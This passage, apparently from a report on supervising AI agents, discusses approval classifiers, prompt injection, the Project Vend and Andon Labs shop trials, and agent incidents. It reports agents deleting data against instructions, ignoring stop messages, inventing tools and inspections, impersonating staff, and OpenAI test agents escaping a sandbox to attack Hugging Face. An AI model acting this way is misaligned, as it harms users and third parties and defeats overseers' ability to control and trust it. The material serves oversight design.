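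Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in skill or type of work. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

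In August 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs published an evaluation of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Anthropic commissioned the work but did not see the 72 scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review, the Codex equivalent, 5.83% succeeded. But even without auto mode or any other added safeguard, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against the newest Claude models. Nearly all of the resistance therefore came from the models, so the test shows little about how much the classifier adds.

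The programmer Simon Willison, who writes about AI agent security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an innocent-looking program before testing. The program then steals the user's data. The classifier receives only an ordinary command, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that can do harm.

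Later research supports him on hidden harm. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that deletes or overwrites a protected file. With six existing safety systems, including auto mode with a different model as its classifier, 35% to 94% of the tasks ended in harm. Their own system cut this to 7.8% by first running each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and judging its effects. It can undo file deletions, but not actions such as sending an email.

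Miss rates vary so much with the kind of action that no single figure describes the classifier:

| Actions tested | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| Invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks devised by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
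| Actions following deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

The last figure comes from researchers at HKUST in Hong Kong and ETH Zurich, as summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* They gave Claude Code routine maintenance jobs, such as cancelling a job or deleting old files, and varied how clearly the request named the target. The classifier missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked. The researchers were looking for its weak spot, so the rate in normal use should be much lower. But Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of the same weakness, and vague requests are common in business. A manager can reduce the risk by naming the order, the amount and the customer in the request.

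A count of blocked actions doesn't measure how well the classifier works either. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 screened actions has about a 10% chance of a block even if the agent does nothing wrong. To find out whether the blocks were justified, Gusto would have to check how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

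### More work than reviewers can read

Automatic approval also lets agents finish more work, which someone may still have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technical director told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and AI had written about 90% of the changes.

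The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Given these percentages and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment must have risen by about two thirds. Careful reviewing increased, but far too little to keep up with the volume, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

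He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and quick fixes were no more common after AI-written changes. The extra human reviews may have caught little, or the automatic reviewers may have replaced them well. The damage may also take longer to appear, since reversals don't capture security holes or code that nobody understands any more. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and the shift in reviewing is a trend over time, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

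The fan-out formula predicts that questions will pile up when one person supervises too many agents. This company avoided part of that queue by letting some work bypass its reviewers. A business can choose in advance which changes a person must review. Otherwise, it may find out later that busy employees have made that choice themselves. The shop's manager could set a minimum number of refunds to read closely each week and slow the agents down if she falls behind.

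Agents still need people during longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on coding agents used by the company's own researchers. Over six months of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A classifier judged both task length and outcome. The figure doesn't separate answering a question from correcting a mistake, and it leaves out failed tasks, some of which may have failed because nobody stepped in.

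By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Agents can run overnight, and the total includes time they spent on work that came to nothing, so the figure doesn't mean that each person ran three agents at once. It does mean that many agents were running while their supervisors were asleep or busy. If other companies' long tasks need help as often as OpenAI's, a manager who starts several in the evening can expect to find some of them waiting for her or off course in the morning.

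## Trial businesses run by agents, and how written feedback steered them

Since 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs have let agents run small real businesses for months at a time. A shop can't take back a sale made at a loss the way a programmer can discard bad code, and its agent will deal with the same customers again the next week. The trials are few, and most of what we know about them comes from the two companies, but they show what people told the agents to change and whether the changes lasted.

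### What people still decided in Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. For about a month in spring 2025, an agent called Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

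Claudius set prices without anyone's approval and lost money as a result. It sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without looking anything up. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a longer period, with newer models and with machines in three cities. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and browse suppliers' websites. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so that a person would have to check every purchase. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were realistic.

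Staff had to step in when the agents made promises, which the purchase check didn't cover. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and a colleague had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Employees also manipulated a vote on the name of a new agent until Claudius announced that one of them was now chief executive, and the people running the project had to take the post back.

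The onion contract and the job offer both failed because a colleague happened to be reading and spoke up. Customers of an ordinary shop have no reason to speak up, and some would rather take a deal that is bad for the shop. The kitchenware shop therefore needs a check on what its agents promise as well as on what they pay. Promises are harder to check because agents make them in ordinary messages, whereas the harness can detect a payment by the tool the agent uses.

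### An agent as the manager

Anthropic also tried having another agent do some of the supervision. It gave Claudius a chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and announced that it had to approve all financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many.

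Much of the generosity had shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Anthropic notes that both give up the whole price of a sale, while a discount gives up only part of it. Suppose that in one month the kitchenware shop grants 50 discounts of €4, ten free items worth €15, ten refunds of €38 and ten credits of €20, for a total of €930. If the numbers then changed as they did under Seymour, the total would rise to €1,655, but a manager whose dashboard counted only discounts would think she had nearly solved the problem.

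Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite its chief executive. Its explanation is that Seymour and Claudius ran on the same model and so shared many blind spots. Both liked the onion contract, for example. If Claudius makes a bad offer in 10% of cases, a reviewer who misses one in ten of those offers lets through a bad offer in 1% of all cases. A reviewer who finds the same offers attractive and misses eight in ten lets one through in 8%. The problem was milder in Shaikh's coding test, but the larger model still did much worse on the tasks that the smaller one had failed.

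The two agents also sometimes chatted all night, and their messages drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this. A rule in the harness ending any exchange between agents after, say, 20 messages without news from a customer or supplier would have stopped it on the first night.

Another new agent, Clothius, did better. It designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and stress balls, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic attributes this partly to the clear division of roles, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink. Custom goods may also be easier to sell at a profit than snacks in an office with free drinks. Still, on this evidence, a business gains more from giving a second agent its own job than from having it approve the work of another agent running the same model.

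### How Andon Labs watched seven machines

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 users and $14,000 in sales. Andon Labs staff could read almost every conversation with customers on Slack. They couldn't read all of the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to one another, so they had other models review these.

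These oversight agents read a short window of recent messages and report obvious misbehaviour as it happens. The windows overlap to keep related messages together. With 40-message windows that overlap by ten, for example, the oversight agent reads a third more text than it would without the overlap, but any exchange of up to ten messages appears whole in at least one window. A promise made on Monday and broken on Friday still won't appear in a single window. The oversight agents also often can't tell whether an agent's statement is true, because the proof lies outside the window. Andon Labs therefore exports the complete logs from time to time and has a reasoning model search them in much longer overlapping pieces. This can reveal problems that develop slowly, but only after they have done damage.

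Andon Labs also gives each agent a place for private notes and tells it that nobody else can see them, but staff and oversight agents read them. Andon Labs has published this method, so future models may learn about it from their training text and write less revealing notes.

In two of the cases in the report, a person stopped the agent before it could do harm, without relying on the agent to notice anything odd. In one, a customer who pretended to have $1 million asked an agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposing a licensing deal, but the email failed human review and was never sent. In the other, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order followed, because a person still had to make the final purchase.

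Escalation worked less well. One agent held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also sold a customer $50,000 of shop credit for $1,000. It wrote to Andon Labs for guidance only after someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, and then cancelled the orders. The agent included the most important figures in its message, costs of about $493,000 against revenue of $40. But it described the customer's $1,000 as an investment and didn't mention the nearly $49,000 of credit the shop still owed him. A manager who answered from the message alone might have cancelled the orders but left the credit in place.

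An agent can also give false answers when asked how it works. One running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart and then waited for a person to press the order button. No such tool existed, but when an Andon Labs founder challenged the agent, it made up a name and settings for it. Another agent, running on a smaller model, said that a pricing team reviewed every price change, and invented names for the team's four members. It also summarized a safety inspection that never happened. These inventions would reassure a supervisor because they describe checks that a careful company would have. The supervisor should look for the tools in the harness and the inspection in the company's files instead of asking the agent.

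The report also describes how one agent behaved when staff didn't reply for a while. Customers were waiting for refunds, which Andon Labs' staff paid by hand. After about half an hour, the agent acting as chief executive was writing in capital letters about a "nuclear" payment crisis, with dozens of words of alarm for every fact. It also made many notes and tasks that had no practical use. Andon Labs observes that such language grows as agents read their own and each other's messages, and that in extreme cases they stop using their tools efficiently. With a deadline for the reply and a default action, the agent would have known what to do in the meantime. The harness could also have paused it until a reply came, so that it didn't keep reacting to its own messages.

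### A shop and a café with human staff

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises and employees. Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna, opened on 1 April. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), Luna received $100,000, internet access and a company credit card, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. It chose the stock and hired staff after phone or video interviews. A monitoring system compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs when Luna breaks a rule. Staff can then step in through Slack.

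The company card gave Luna much more freedom than Claudius, which had needed a person for every purchase. According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice on the website of its shop, Andon Market, the agent makes most of its decisions alone and takes broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic doubts to "the Board". But Luna showed no doubt about its order of 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom, which The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes. It put the other 999 on sale. A person approving purchases would have spotted the order within seconds, but a system that looks for broken rules would probably have missed it unless someone had written a rule about quantities.

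etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 of the budget remained by September. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and running the AI had cost about the same. These figures exclude the hours Andon Labs' staff spent on supervision, which an ordinary business would have to pay for. Citing Spiegel Online, etailment adds that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law unless the employees watched out for it themselves.

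An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the first weeks. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, and the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. They later filled a shelf with Mona's strangest purchases and called it the "Hall of Shame".

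The baristas can catch such mistakes because they know what the kitchen can do, but they are also correcting their boss. Complaining about their own working hours is much harder than joking about eggs. One barista told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Nova News as *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, that Mona messages him at all hours of the night, forgets his holiday requests and asks him to pay for supplies himself. Andon Labs formally employs all the workers, so they can turn to a human employer. Its local representative handles the till and technical matters, but Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) notes that she rarely comes by because Mona is meant to manage without her.

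Problems can also arise when an agent is offline. Two visitors to Andon Market in June wanted to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised them to, and the purchase took about two weeks of emails. A business that relies on an agent should decide in advance what its staff may do without it, starting with taking payment.

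Neither business is making a profit. The café drew 50 to 80 customers a day in its first weeks. But in November, Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

### Who decided the dismissal

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee, as far as the company knew the first time an AI boss had done so. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy that set a formal warning for three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook containing the policy had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

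Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory thoroughly and to consider whether the employee was the right fit. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and only later dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. According to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna had said that the news should come in a conversation, which in practice meant from a human. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that the company would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but that the dismissal was justified.

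People raised the question, reviewed Luna's recommendation and acted on it. Andon Labs says it had to remind Luna to act. The wording of the reminder also matters, because asking whether someone is the right fit suggests that they may not be. The same company prompted the decision and reviewed it, so the review wasn't an independent check. An employer who wanted an independent check could give the attendance record to someone who hadn't seen Luna's recommendation and ask what they would do.

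Andon Labs also replayed the situation with seven leading models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict and weaker ones were more hesitant, so the verdict is less likely to have been a quirk of one model. But a replay can't show whether those models would have kept track of the policy over months of running a shop, as Luna had failed to do.

Simple software could have done that part. The worker was on time for only six of 23 shifts, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift. If those shifts fell within 30 days and the worker had no excuse, a counter in the harness could have flagged the lateness then, without Luna having to remember it.

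It is unclear how Luna had handled the lateness before that. The Next Web and Ynet mention escalating warnings and extra training, while The Star says Luna routinely forgave it and etailment counts 27 late arrivals at the shop without a warning. Luna's own log may not settle the question, because in July Luna recorded "no issue" when an employee who had announced a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late. A dashboard connected to the door lock would have shown the late opening, which one relying on Luna's attendance figures would have missed.

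### Where a manager's correction can go

When a manager corrects an agent, her words can end up in one of four places. Each depends on something different to work.

| Where the correction is | What it depends on | What happened in the trials |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The remark still being in the context window | Claudius agreed to end discounts and offered them again within days |
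| Standing instructions | The agent following what the harness gives it at every session | A rule to research prices first helped, but agents gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to |
| The agent's memory | The agent saving the rule and looking it up at the right moment | Luna lost track of its own attendance policy |
| A limit enforced by software | Someone having foreseen the case and built the limit correctly | Agents that couldn't pay never completed a purchase on their own |

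In the first phase of Project Vend, a correction about discounts didn't last. An employee asked the agent, Claudius, why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius praised the point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Claudius could take notes, so it may have saved the plan and then ignored it, or it may never have saved it. An agent's agreement in conversation is weak evidence that it will change its behavior, so the manager still has to check whether it saved the correction and is following it.

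Standing instructions keep an agent from forgetting feedback, but they don't guarantee that it will comply. Andon Labs found that agents gave discounts even after explicit orders not to, which it attributes to training that makes models eager to please whoever is writing to them. The customer's request is also more recent and specific than the instruction. In the second phase of Project Vend, better instructions did reduce unwise discounts, though Anthropic adds that customers had begun to tire of asking. The rule that clearly helped told Claudius to look up the cost before quoting a price, so it specified when to act, unlike an instruction such as "Be careful with discounts."

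Memory can hold far more text than standing instructions can, since those take up room in the context window at every session. It suits facts that matter only occasionally, such as a barista's holiday dates, but the agent has to think to look them up. Luna's attendance policy was evidently still stored somewhere, since a deep search led Luna back to it, yet for months no late arrival prompted Luna to search. A short standing instruction, such as "Before you answer a message about lateness, read the attendance policy," can prompt the agent to look while the full policy stays in memory.

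A correction can also be too narrow, even if the agent remembers it. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona, the café's AI agent, signed emails to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department with the names of Andon Labs employees because it expected officials to answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did it again under another colleague's name. Mona may have lost the correction, or it may have taken it as a ban on the first name only. Repeating the ban would help only in the first case. A wider rule, such as "sign every email as Mona, the café's AI agent", covers both, and a harness that adds the signature automatically doesn't rely on Mona to follow a rule.

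The kitchenware shop's manager has the same choice with her rule about broken lids. Suppose she puts it in the standing instructions and the refund agent follows it 95% of the time. With 20 lid claims a month, the agent will wrongly offer about one refund a month, which is probably acceptable for a €38 kettle. If it isn't, she can have the harness reject any refund for a broken lid unless the record shows that the agent has offered a new lid. That takes a programmer's time, and it will occasionally block a justified refund, for instance when the manufacturer no longer makes the lid. Starting with the written rule makes sense, and she can move it into software if breaches are frequent or expensive.

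The trials don't show how much longer a correction lasts in one place than in another, because nobody gave the same correction to identical agents and changed only where they kept it, and the models and tools also changed along the way. She could run a small test on copies of the refund agent that can't reach real customers. She would give one copy the lid rule as a remark, put it in the memory of a second, and add it to the standing instructions of a third. After a day, a week and a month of ordinary work, she would send each copy ten invented lid claims, with the customer insisting on a refund in half of them. A copy that fails only when the customer insists still has the rule but gives in, while one that also fails on the other claims has probably lost the rule.

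### Is safety from humans in the loop a mirage?

Andon Labs' profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator (*Andon Labs*) states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." The company wants to build organisations that run safely without humans in the loop. It relies on AI control, research on keeping AI systems safe through monitoring and restrictions even if the models misbehave. Key4biz's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying that AI-run businesses will come anyway, and that it would rather be among those who monitor every interaction.

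There is a good case for this view. Staff could not read everything that seven vending machines produced, and businesses run by agents will produce far more. In the experiments with reviewers, people approved many bad actions even while looking at them. A company that relies on a person who is too busy or tired to notice problems may overestimate its safety and neglect restrictions that would work without her. Competition will also push companies to remove anyone who slows the agents down.

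Andon Labs' practice is less radical than the slogan. A person stopped the email to MIT and the sale of $5 MacBooks, and the company says in its safety report that it will keep people in the loop for high-stakes actions until it is certain that the models and controls can resist such tricks. In 2026, its staff enforced labour law and reviewed the dismissal. The slogan and the practice are compatible if the slogan is about a future with too many agents for people to supervise, and the practice is what is sensible now.

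Andon Labs chose which incidents to publish, so we don't know how many bad emails its reviewers let through. Software restrictions without a human reviewer haven't passed a comparable test either, and at Andon Market, which had a monitoring system, people still had to remind Luna of its own policy. So far, the cases support keeping a person at the few points where an agent commits money, signs something or affects someone's job, and leaving the rest to software limits and monitoring.

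These trials are weaker evidence about larger companies. Y Combinator lists Andon Labs as a team of ten, and its staff's job is to study these businesses. Someone supervising 40 shops might never have noticed that one employee in San Francisco kept arriving late.

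## Incidents: how long it took to notice and stop an agent

A manager who takes weeks to notice that an employee is often late can still put things right, but she may have only minutes to act when an agent is trading shares or deleting files. The harm the agent does depends on the time people take to notice the problem, the time they take to decide on a stop, and the time the stop takes to work. If harm builds up at a steady rate, the total is that rate multiplied by the sum of these three delays.

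Suppose the kitchenware shop's purchasing agent orders €400 of saucepans every five minutes. The manager notices after two hours, spends five minutes deciding what to do and needs one minute to stop it. By then the agent has placed about 25 orders, worth €10,000. A faster stop button would prevent one order at most, whereas an alert after the third order would prevent about 20. A business should therefore find out which delay is longest before paying to shorten one. Noticing, deciding and stopping each took the longest in at least one of the incidents below.

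### Knight Capital: 45 minutes and $460 million

The best-documented case involves ordinary trading software with no AI. Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

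Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before, a technician had installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the rest. So the eighth server kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. The shop's purchasing agent kept buying saucepans for much the same reason.

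In about 45 minutes, Knight's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million a minute.

From 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails about the error to a group of employees. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff almost immediately saw a large volume of positions building up in one account. They spent nearly all of the 45 minutes working out what was wrong and how to stop it.

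Knight's monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million in under a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it knew how to build such a control.

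Staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers then began sending faulty orders too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, staff had to weigh the cost of a halt while diagnosing the fault. Knight was losing $10 million a minute, so waiting one minute cost as much as a needless $10 million disconnection would have, although nobody in the room could have known the exact rate.

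Halting the router stopped new orders, but Knight still held the shares and lost $460 million on them. It also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by using leftover test data to quote prices. It fixed that one system but didn't check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised this habit of preventing only the exact problem that had just occurred.

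### Two agents that deleted live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent made by the company Replit when the agent deleted his production database (the live data a business runs on). He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent was to change nothing. According to his posts on X, the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and then told him he couldn't restore them. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

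The agent afterwards acknowledged the freeze and wrote that it had "panicked". This suggests that the instruction wasn't lost, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as Andon Labs found when an agent invented a shopping-cart tool. It is clearer that the freeze existed only as text. Lemkin complained that Replit offered no way to enforce one, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing separate test and production databases and a mode in which the agent only plans. An emergency stop would not have helped Lemkin, because deleting a database takes seconds.

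Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had time to react when an AI agent began deleting her emails in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers and can direct from a phone. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* quotes her instruction to the agent, which was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway and continued after she twice told it to stop, in different words. In her own post, reproduced in PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* (2026), she says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and ran to the computer. She killed the processes there, and the deletions ended.

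Yue believes her first instruction was probably lost during compaction, when the software shortens a long conversation. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the agent had earned her trust by doing well on a small "toy" inbox, and she thinks her much larger real inbox triggered the compaction. If so, the agent passed its test partly because the test was too small to cause the failure. A shop that tests its refund agent on 20 claims runs the same risk when the agent handles 1,000.

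Compaction can explain why the agent lost an old instruction, but it hardly explains why two messages that had just arrived failed to stop it. Yue's account doesn't establish whether the model read them and kept going or the harness held them back until the agent had finished what it was doing. Either way, typing a request was the wrong way to stop the agent, because it worked only if the model received the message and complied. Killing the process required neither, but Yue had to be at the machine to do it. She had noticed the problem immediately, so all of the delay came after she decided to stop the agent.

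### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software, with reduced safeguards and in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find a way to cheat on the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not intended to exist, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

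The chronology below comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded an internal software store until it failed | OpenAI took the store offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
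| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Gained further control of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
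| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 23 to 29 July | | OpenAI shut down the family of models involved |

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the break-in, so detection wasn't the main failure in June. The responders correctly traced the alert to the hacking test, and the staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the test. Knowing the source probably made the activity look harmless, since agents are expected to hack during such a test. Some employees had seen the message board in May, but incident response leaders still didn't understand its significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

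On 5 July, OpenAI stopped the agents by taking the compromised store offline, withdrawing their credentials and blocking the weakness they had used. The rebuilt store came online early on 6 July, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again. OpenAI had closed the route it knew about, much as Knight had after its test-data loss, but it had restarted the same tests with agents that still had the same reasons to look for another route.

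No one at OpenAI halted the attack itself. METR found that activity fell sharply after many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't establish. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. The break-in had started on a Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

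Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of several signals revealed the intrusion. Staff then tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked material that contained real attack commands, which delayed the investigation. They switched to an open model on their own computers and finished in hours instead of the days such work would usually take. The company now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

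OpenAI found out about the attack indirectly. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI first approached Hugging Face to ask whether it was itself a victim. The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and at first showed no link to the attack. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in its own investigation, and OpenAI realised from this match that the two companies were probably dealing with the same incident. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

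### From the alert to the last shutdown

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. At 14:43, agents were reading 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. By 15:59, they had taken full control of one of the underlying machines. At 17:34, three minutes before the first stops, one agent solved the test problem.

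OpenAI has since introduced a rule for alerts from monitors that read the models' reasoning and actions. If the staff who are paged can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. The company is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds. Under the 30-minute rule, staff would have paused the tests on 19 July by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored keys. It is less certain that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert that day was accurate, but responders can easily treat an alert as false once they have an explanation for it. The rule will work better if an alert counts as false only when the activity it reported didn't happen.

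According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company reached this conclusion afterwards, when it knew what to look for. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had already let the test continue after an alert.

After stopping the tests, responders still had to clean up what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. A day earlier, agents running on a different model had found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. An agent can therefore still have an effect after its run ends if its files and passwords remain where another agent can find them.

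OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to shut down. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving the model family had ended, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version that was still running with little traffic. A company needs an up-to-date list of its agents to be sure it has stopped them all. The shop's manager has only three agents to track, but a business with 300 agents in several departments may not know how many it has.

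Hugging Face could cancel the stolen passwords and rebuild its machines, but it couldn't take back the four private code repositories the agents had downloaded. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently related to the hacking tests.

### The Australian Medicare portal

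OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The access was discovered in August, one to three months later, and the Australian government was notified in September, two to four months after the access.

The time between discovering an incident and telling the victim matters separately from the time it takes to stop the agent. Even after the agent has finished, the owner of the system can't check its records, change its passwords or warn the people affected until it learns of the incident. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and could respond within days. A victim that notices nothing depends entirely on the company that ran the agent to tell it. The kitchenware shop's escalation path should therefore include notifying outsiders who are affected. If the message agent sends one customer's address to another, the manager has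 to stop the agent and tell the first customer.

### A pause, and what OpenAI changed before the restart

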